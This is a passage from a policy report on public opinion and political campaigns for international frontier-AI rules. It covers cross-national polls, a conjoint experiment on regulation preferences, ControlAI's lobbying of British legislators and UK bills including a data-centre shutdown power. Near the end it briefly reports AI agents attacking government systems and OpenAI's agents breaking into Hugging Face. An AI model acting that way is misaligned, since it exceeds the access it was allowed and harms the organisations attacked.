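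The other claim is that public opinion influences policy once people care about the issue. By September 1963, about four in five Americans supported the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, roughly the same share as supported the treaty that failed in 1999. The Senate approved the 1963 treaty by 80 votes to 19. Radioactive fallout from the tests had been turning up in children's milk, which made the subject hard to ignore. President Kennedy also campaigned for the treaty, the Soviet Union had already signed it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it their qualified support. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but the level of public support cannot explain the different outcomes.

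Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that public attitudes will probably matter even more for today's emerging technologies, because people buy them, use them every day and hear about them in presidential debates. Singer's historical example, the American push to land on the moon, supports this only in part. Public alarm at Soviet successes in space helped start the programme, but in polls through most of the 1960s a majority of Americans did not think it was worth the cost.

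In surveys and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel, Singer found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced a technological rival, and that they responded hawkishly to threats even when new defences protected them. If Americans react the same way, drawing more public attention to AI could increase demands for export controls as easily as demands for a treaty. The result would depend largely on whether the event that drew their attention looked like an accident or an attack.

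### Which obstacle weighs most for AI

Low salience is probably the most important obstacle at present, because removing any one of the others would probably change less.

Americans are closely divided on working with other countries on AI, so few officials would have a reason to act even if they knew exactly where the public stood. Taking away the companies' access would not help much either, since several of the largest companies asked for limits in September and the president said no. Party leaders have not yet fought over an AI treaty, so their influence threatens a future agreement more than it explains why there isn't one now.

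The need for China's consent is a more plausible explanation. American public opinion can't secure that consent, and any limit on the pace of frontier AI would do little without it. But the United States has also not taken many steps that don't require China's agreement. It could have required companies to test their most capable models, taken part in the safety institutes' joint tests with allies, or tried to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Large majorities in both parties support domestic testing in particular. An administration can ignore these majorities because very few people will change their vote over the issue.

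Voters could quickly come to care more about frontier AI, as they did about data centres this year. If they cared about it as much as they cared about the Iran war in October, domestic testing would be the easiest policy for Congress to deliver. A president who then sought a treaty would still have to find terms acceptable to both the Chinese government and an American public that does not trust it.

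## National differences in AI optimism and governments' positions

Most polls on AI rules come from the United States, but an agreement on frontier AI would need other governments too. People in many other countries worry much less about AI than Americans do. So far, governments with worried publics have not consistently supported international rules more than governments with hopeful publics have.

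### How attitudes differ

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries on how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, as were 48% of Brazilians and 39% of Britons. The share was about three in ten in South Africa, Germany and Japan, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Israel had the highest share of people who were more excited than concerned, at 29%.

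Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the polling company Ipsos's 2025 results for 30 countries, including China, which Pew did not survey. Excitement about AI products was highest in China and Indonesia. In China, 78% of people expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all 30 countries. More than 80% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years.

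In the same Ipsos survey, 59% of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous. Nervousness rose faster in India than anywhere else, by 14 percentage points in a year. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that by 2026 almost equal shares of people worldwide were excited and nervous about AI, and that many were both.

### Why some countries are more hopeful

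People in poorer, fast-growing countries may expect AI to raise their incomes. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Mexico and India expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys, while 67% of Americans expected it to destroy jobs. But most people in Japan and South Korea, which are rich and slow-growing, were also hopeful about jobs, and Brazilians were almost as worried as Americans despite being much poorer. People who are hopeful about jobs may also support regulation. In another Ipsos survey, 54% of Indians but only 33% of Japanese thought it more important to protect industries through regulation than to advance science and medicine through AI.

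Trust in government may also help explain these differences. Ipsos found that 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and people in both countries are very hopeful about the technology. The United States came last, at 31%. Trust was almost as low in Japan, at 32%, yet few Japanese are mainly concerned about AI.

It is also unclear whether excitement about AI leads people to trust regulators or the reverse. People who are excited about AI tend to trust every regulator more, including foreign ones. Pew Research Center found that in Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Some people may be more trusting in general. Trust also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months into a Republican presidency, 54% of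 Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI.

News coverage could also matter, since people in richer countries have heard much more about AI. In Pew's survey, 47% of Americans had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% of Indians. If most coverage is alarming, that could explain American worry, but the Japanese had heard the most, at 53%. Within countries, people who are online almost constantly have heard more about AI than others and are more excited about it. A fair test would compare the content of newspaper and social media coverage of AI in each country.

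Some of the gap comes from who answers surveys. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated, and that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more AI use in richer countries. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. But people who join online panels may still differ from people of the same age and education who don't.

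Pew interviewed Indians in person, and Poushter and colleagues still found little worry about AI, so the low level of concern in India does not come from online panels alone. But only 16% of Indians were mainly excited, about the same as in Germany, and roughly a quarter did not answer the question. Many Indians probably have no view of AI yet, and online surveys miss most of these people.

Censorship is a further problem in China, where respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes, especially if the survey company knows who they are. Researchers can sometimes get around this with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody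 has to admit to it. Without such a check, surveys probably overstate Chinese enthusiasm by an unknown amount.

### China's proposals

China's government has made more proposals for global AI institutions than the United States has. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American non-profit that warns about superintelligence, traces them to two main documents. One is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023. It calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and laws, and supports talks within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive blocs and technological barriers, a complaint about American chip controls.

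In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan on AI governance. The White House had released its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, sees the two governments as competing for legitimacy in the eyes of other countries. China Daily, a state newspaper, says that China treats AI as a global public good and contrasts this with the American plan. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had called AI safety a global public good. Calling AI itself a public good sounds more like a promise of access, which many developing countries want.

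China may struggle to turn its proposals into leadership because, although many people think it is ahead in AI, few trust it to regulate the technology. Clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries polled by the consultancy Public First said that China had overtaken the United States, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Indonesians and South Africans trusted China more than the United States, and in 19 countries younger adults trusted China more than older ones did. A body based in Shanghai might therefore attract members in Africa and Southeast Asia more easily than in Europe.

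### Does optimism predict a government's position?

The table lists eight countries in order of public concern. It shows the laws in place at the end of 2025, the year of both surveys.

| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | UN scientific panel | Endorsed Paris summit text, 2025 | General AI law, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 31% | Voted against its members | No | None at federal level |
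| Brazil | 48% | 48% | Did not oppose | Yes | Bill through the Senate only |
| Britain | 39% | 39% | Did not oppose | No | None |
| South Africa | 30% | 55% | Did not oppose | Yes | None |
| Germany | 29% | 49% | Helps fund it | Yes | EU AI Act |
| Japan | 28% | 32% | Helps fund it | Yes | Law without penalties |
| India | 19% | 65% | Did not oppose | Yes | Guidelines only |
| China | No figure | No figure | Did not oppose | Yes | Binding rules on generative AI |

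Neither support for international AI rules nor domestic law follows public concern. The United States and Britain have some of the most worried publics, yet they were the two countries that refused to endorse the Paris text. The United States and India are at opposite ends of the concern column, and neither had a general AI law. China, whose public seems the most excited, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

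Seven countries are too few to show whether worried publics make governments refuse agreements. Those are the only countries with figures for concern, and the two that refused to sign, Britain and the United States, are both among the three most worried. Even if concern had nothing to do with signing, there would be a one-in-seven chance of this, because 3 of the 21 possible pairs of countries come from the three most worried. Britain and the United States are also among the three countries with the least trust in government, are close military allies, and are home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. With so few cases, any trait they share could seem to explain their refusal.

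Changes over time are a better test of whether public opinion shapes governments' positions. The United States signed summit texts in 2023 and 2024, refused in 2025 and signed again in 2026. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and 52% were a year later. Opinion this steady cannot explain a position that changed twice. A new president and a change in what the texts said explain it much better.

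A stronger study would record what all 30 or so countries in the Ipsos survey did about the same texts over several years, and account for wealth and alliances. Researchers would still have to work out whether public opinion or the government's position came first, because a government that spends years praising AI may produce an optimistic public.

Optimism about AI is also a poor predictor of whether people want it regulated. In a seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, support for regulating AI was strongest among Chinese respondents and weakest among Indians, who were the least worried of the seven publics with figures in the table.

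### What seven publics chose

In a conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 respondents to compare hypothetical proposals for AI rules. Each person compared nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read roughly equal amounts about possible benefits and risks. The proposals varied in their aim, who made the rules and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from one to seven.

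The public clearly prefers safety to innovation, but only slightly prefers international rules to national ones. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 61% of the time. When one was national and the other international, they chose the international one about 53% of the time. The overall gaps, 12 points in favour of safety and three in favour of international rules, understate these preferences because they include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals shared the feature being compared.

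The results differed by country. The first column of figures comes from a separate question about whether AI requires regulation, answered on a scale from one (strongly disagree) to seven (strongly agree).

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Weakly safety | Governments | National |
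| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Slightly companies | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Weakly safety | No clear preference | International |

The safety preference in China was too small to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth. Brazilians and South Africans may be more open to company rules because they doubt that their governments can regulate complex technology.

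Respondents who thought their country should work with others even at some cost to its sovereignty had a sizeable preference for international rules, while those who disagreed had almost none. Left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed. Highly educated respondents with high incomes and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did, by about 8.5 points, but were no more supportive of international rules. Officials mostly come from this group, so their priorities on safety may differ from those of voters.

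The evidence for a preference for international rules has several weaknesses. The preference was nearly three points larger in the last set of questions than in the first, a difference about as large as the preference itself. Respondents may have come to like the idea more as they thought about it, or they may have been getting tired. The samples also came from online panels. In India, 58% of respondents were in the highest education group and 5% in the lowest, so the researchers gave some less educated respondents 17 times the average weight. Fewer than half of the Indian respondents passed an attention check, though results for the people who passed, across all countries, were much the same.

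The Chinese results may again reflect self-censorship. Respondents chose between two bundles of features, so nobody had to say outright that foreign rules would be better than Beijing's, but "national" was still the safer answer. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to survey-answering habits, so they rely mainly on the choices rather than the ratings.

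Chinese respondents who prefer national rules do not necessarily disagree with their government's official position. The 2023 Initiative supports a UN institution but also stresses each country's sovereignty, so respondents could cite it in support of either national or international rules. Even so, the government's proposal for a world AI organisation is more internationalist than the average Chinese respondent's view, which suggests that the government did not make it to please the public.

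Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated how popular each combination of features would be. Across the seven countries, people most favoured rules that aimed at safety, came from governments and applied internationally. They least favoured rules that promoted innovation, came from companies and applied nationally, a combination the researchers see as close to current American policy. The researchers conclude that governments' positions differ from what their citizens want. This conclusion is fair for the choice between safety and innovation, but weaker for the choice between national and international rules, on which Americans are evenly split.

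### Trust between the two rivals

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most on AI governance and the other country's government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between.

These findings suggest that the two publics would be most wary of an agreement that relies on trusting the other government to comply. They might accept an agreement more easily if research institutes or another third party checked compliance, though Li did not ask about that.

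People who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted all the actors more, including the rival government. Li therefore suggests that leaders could narrow the gap by talking about shared benefits. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show that changing people's minds about AI would change whom they trust. The advice could also backfire. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky had the strongest preference for safety rules, so a campaign that convinced people that AI is beneficial might make them trust Beijing or Washington more but care less about the safety rules the two governments were supposed to agree on.

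Future Chinese officials may be more open to cooperation than the general public. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* describes a survey in which students strongly supported regulation and leaned toward the view that China and the United States must cooperate to make AI safe. The same students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. If they later negotiate for China, they may be willing to talk but give little weight to misalignment, the danger that most worries Western campaigners.

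### Where publics agree about military AI

The nine-country survey on military AI found more agreement. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports that people in every country, including China and the United States, gave their lowest support to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The question described a defensive system, so an offensive one would probably have been even less popular. Support was not very low, however, as only the British average, 3.89 on a scale from one to seven, fell below the midpoint.

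Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so two random Germans would typically differ almost as much as a German and an American. About half of the difference between countries disappeared once the researchers accounted for individual attitudes, such as how useful people thought AI was and how willing they were to use military force. Support was high in both China and Taiwan, which have very different political systems and might one day fight each other. A country's form of government is therefore a poor guide to what its people think about military AI.

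The finding fits the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November, since keeping humans involved is popular in both countries. But the two publics share a concern about the danger without agreeing on who should control it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules on AI in warfare, while Americans again had no clear preference. Most people in an American poll supported a treaty with UN inspections, but only after reading about one. There seems to be no comparable Chinese poll.

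### Why the two leading AI powers stand apart

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views on AI follow their country's competitive position, as their views on trade and the environment do. A country that leads in AI has more to lose from common rules, and its citizens may sense this.

A simpler explanation than rivalry is that Americans and Chinese are less interested in international rules because they need them less. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. An American who wants OpenAI regulated can ask Congress, and a Chinese citizen can expect Beijing to regulate DeepSeek, but a German or a Brazilian cannot get either company regulated at its source without some kind of international agreement. If this explanation is right, Americans and Chinese should become more interested in international rules when national ones work badly, whereas rivalry would lead them to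 resist international rules even then. A survey could test this by telling half the respondents that foreign models pose the greater danger.

The contrast between the two powers and the rest may also be smaller than it looks. Finding a statistically clear preference in Germany but not in the United States does not prove that Germans and Americans differ, because both estimates are uncertain and the preferences are small. The Chinese result contrasts more strongly because it is in the opposite direction.

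If the pattern is real, public demand for international rules is strongest in countries whose governments have the least influence over frontier AI. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Voters in Britain or India can push their governments to support UN bodies and sign summit texts, which most governments do anyway, but they cannot make the US or Chinese government limit its own companies.

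The two publics do not seem hostile to a deal, however. Chinese, American and European respondents gave fairly similar support to the combination of safety, government authority and international rules. A president who wanted an agreement could probably win support for it more easily than if most Americans already opposed the idea, at least until the other party attacked it.

The experiment also left out the kind of agreement the two governments are most likely to reach, in which each promises the other to enforce similar safety rules on its own companies under its own law. Chinese respondents who prefer national rules might well accept such an agreement, and so might Americans who distrust Beijing, if the United States could verify that China was complying.

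## Campaigns aimed at officials and campaigns aimed at the public

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and campaigners for international limits have responded in two ways. Some brief legislators and officials directly, hoping that a few well-informed politicians will act on an issue most voters ignore. Others try to make voters care enough that politicians have to act. Many organisations do a little of both.

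Briefing politicians takes few resources, since the House of Commons has only 650 members. Low public attention helps at this stage, because an MP whose voters and party have no settled view of superintelligence risks little by taking a position on it. But the MP can then do nothing further without much risk, and companies have far more staff to brief the same people.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for campaigns aimed at the public. They argue that when voters give an issue little weight, officials and organised interests decide it, which in AI favours the technology industry. They cite campaigns on civil rights, the climate and gun rights that pushed their issues up the political agenda. However, such campaigns cost much more, and campaigners cannot control what an alarmed public asks for.

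### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI began contacting British legislators in late 2024, without knowing any of them. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About three staff did the work. Of the signers, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Both writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI.

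About 48.5% of the politicians who met with ControlAI and did not already support its campaign signed after the meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 40 to 50 other signatories probably signed by email or had made up their minds beforehand. Politicians who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who decline, so the rate would probably fall if ControlAI tried to meet every member of Parliament.

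ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* repeats the 2023 extinction statement and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep the party's own promise. The statement does not mention a ban or a treaty.

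People can also sign it for different reasons. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords and a leading figure in the campaign, wants the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat and to invest seriously in Britain's own AI capabilities. Many people who fear superintelligence would not want another country to join the race.

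lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest. Three of the eight mainly counted voters, local councillors or members of all-party parliamentary groups, which makes them hard to compare. The table covers the other five. The yearly rates are simple divisions of the totals in the post.

| Campaign | Legislators who signed | Time | Legislators a year | MPs a year |
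|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law), from 2005 | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership), from 2011 | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill), from 2020 | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against climate targets) | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 17 at most |
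| Conservative Environment Network, from 2010 | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 9 |

Only the Big Ask recruited legislators faster than ControlAI, but among MPs alone ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. MPs matter more than the other signers because a British government depends on votes in the Commons and the devolved legislatures have no say over national AI law.

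ControlAI started from a much weaker position than the People's Pledge. Before the Pledge launched, a poll had found 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of the launch. When ControlAI began, only one serving legislator in the world had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The Big Ask and the People's Pledge are the two campaigns in the table whose main demand became law, and both relied on pressure from constituents. For the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. By contrast, ControlAI's British subscribers had sent about 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

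### From signatures to legislation

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it and 11 MPs co-sponsored it, so at most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed the statement sponsored the amendment.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out a proposal that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or the AI systems it ran, if AI was contributing to a security breach with a reasonable likelihood of catastrophic harm. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold emergency exercises, and could challenge an order in the High Court. The government would also report every six months on possible causes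 of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

The Commons considered the amendment alongside many others on 16 June, but in September peers were still asking for a "kill switch". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the objection that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. A shutdown order would stop a dangerous model running in a British data centre but not one running in Virginia.

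On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law because the government controls most parliamentary time. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to build "a coalition of the willing", according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A ban goes much further than the campaign statement, so these legislators were making more than an easy gesture.

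The government declined to support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), a written question and answer, Lord Goldsmith, who signed the letter, asked what the government was discussing with other countries about regulating superintelligence. A minister described the existing regulators and the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts, but announced nothing new.

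At Labour's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because it lacked the data centres and copyright law made it illegal to train frontier models. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training.

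The government then shifted its position somewhat. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how the cyber bill could cover "loss of control risks", for example through the reporting of near misses. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later it tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

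Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the amendment went much further. She wrote that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect and test AI developers anywhere in the world, and to impose sanctions on those that refused. She objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine it, and that a country dependent on American and Chinese models could lose early access to them. According to research she cited, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

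### Did the campaign change policy?

The timing is consistent with campaigning having had some influence. Sobel had identified the cyber bill as a way to introduce AI rules seven months before the government used it for that purpose, and Narayan promised to discuss proposals with parliamentarians. But the October amendment did not include the shutdown power or the ban. It was closer in subject to another amendment before the Commons in June, which would have required technical data on AI-related incidents to be sent to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. By early October there were also reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada, which would have alarmed ministers even without a campaign.

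In his own account, Burnham does not credit the campaign. According to the Prime Minister's Office, his warning on 30 November came from conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Such accounts can leave out influences that politicians have forgotten or prefer not to mention. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's Office, but before Burnham took over.

The campaign's clearest effect is on Parliament. On 19 November, Ben Lake, an early signer from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Sobel's bill had been due for debate six days earlier, but MPs evidently did not reach it.

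ControlAI has focused on backbench MPs and peers, and companies on ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Many of those meetings may have had nothing to do with safety rules. But a minister who hears mostly from companies can refuse the roughly 45 MPs from several parties who had signed by May, as long as the rest of the governing party stays loyal.

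ControlAI has begun the same work elsewhere. In about nine months, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers, and a Washington staff equivalent to slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices. Individual legislators have more scope in Congress than in Parliament, because the president does not control the congressional timetable.

### Taking the case to the public

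The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Within months the statement had more than 100,000 signatures.

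Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one proposed a policy and was not signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. Its condition would be hard to apply because nobody said who would decide whether a consensus existed. No government adopted the policy. The September 2026 letter to Burnham asked for something similar, but it was signed by legislators, whom a prime minister has more reason to answer.

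A month before the statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that developers grow AI systems without understanding or controlling the goals that result, and that a superintelligence with almost any such goals would kill everyone in pursuing them. It calls for an international treaty to halt the work, with monitoring of the world's advanced chips and the use of force against violators if necessary. The book became a bestseller in the United States.

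Selling a book to people curious about its argument is easier than getting them to act on that argument. The clearest sign that the idea has reached Washington is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new agency that would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The book's contribution is hard to judge because Sanders had long attacked the AI industry on economic grounds.

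Protesters have made the same demand in the street. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, held small demonstrations in several countries before the Seoul summit in 2024. In June 2025 a few dozen of its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. Two months later PauseAI released a letter in which 60 British legislators made the same accusation. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The protest was too small to put pressure on a company or a minister, but it gave the legislators a specific complaint to sign.

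Campaigners and companies also spent money on the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, had backers including the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose large spending in 2024 had made many legislators wary of opposing that industry. Public First, which favours regulation, received $20 million from Anthropic, so an AI company funded much of the pro-regulation campaign too.

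This kind of spending puts pressure on officials through voters, but it need not change what voters think about AI. Advertisements against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was the main target in the primaries, attacked him over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. They were meant to show other legislators that sponsoring an AI bill might hurt them politically. The industry's poor results in November probably weakened that threat, although Bores lost.

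### Which messages work

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about three times. Because respondents had to choose between messages, they could not rate them all highly.

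Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which did well whatever the wording. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked worst or second-worst with most groups, and came fourth even among people aged 18 to 24, the group that liked them most. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The researchers think a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may catch people's attention but then provoke them to dismiss it.

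The experiment ranked messages against each other, so it shows that the alternatives did better than extinction warnings, not that those warnings have no effect. It also measured what people said would move them, without checking whether anyone signed a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, since people worried about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. The fieldwork ended the day before the Statement on Superintelligence and nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so people may now find loss of control less abstract.

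A further difficulty for international cooperation is that parents worried about chatbots and clerks worried about losing their jobs want things a national government can provide alone. Drawing attention to these issues could produce strong laws on children's safety and retraining without anyone asking for talks with China. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the general public pressure to create demand for broader rules. That is plausible for domestic testing, but the American protests against data centres in 2026 did not lead to pressure for a treaty.

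An older experiment directly tested messages about the rivalry with China. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) told American adults that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that the race would end in a catastrophic war. The third also warned of war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

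People weakly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so most did not see the two policies as alternatives. Most of the articles had little effect, but Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see the policies as alternatives. Hawking's appeal to common humanity described the same danger but had no clear effect. The two articles differed in both messenger and wording, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Opinion of Musk has also split along party lines since then, so the same article might have quite a different effect today.

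Legislators seem to respond to a different message, about sovereignty and national security. ControlAI's statement opens with extinction, but Sobel's speech introducing his bill was mostly about sovereignty, and he described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He made a similar case in the magazine PoliticsHome, calling superintelligence a national security threat to raise at the G20. A security argument gives an MP a reason to act that sounds like ordinary government business.

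### Three precedents

| Campaign | Whom it targeted | What it won | Did the main powers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–1984 | American voters, then Congress | A non-binding resolution in the House of Representatives | No, neither side froze its arsenal |
| Landmine ban, 1992–1997 | Sympathetic governments, with public support | A binding treaty | No, the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
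| Nuclear ban treaty, 2007–2017 | Diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons | A binding treaty | No nuclear-armed state joined |

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. Supporters took the idea to town meetings and churches. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters in eight of nine states approved freeze referendums. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, and the Senate rejected the freeze in October.

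The campaign drew public attention to the issue but did not get its policy adopted. It may still have influenced President Ronald Reagan, who gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984 and signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Some historians credit the peace movement with pushing him to negotiate. Others point out that the treaty followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, and that his 1984 election campaign gave him a reason to sound peaceful. The freeze campaign also encouraged movements in Western Europe, which makes its own effect harder to isolate.

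Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Its members brought survivors to meetings, gave diplomats technical evidence, and worked closely with governments that were already sympathetic. After formal arms talks, which required consensus, produced only weak limits, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing countries to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. Public sympathy helped, particularly after Princess Diana walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997.

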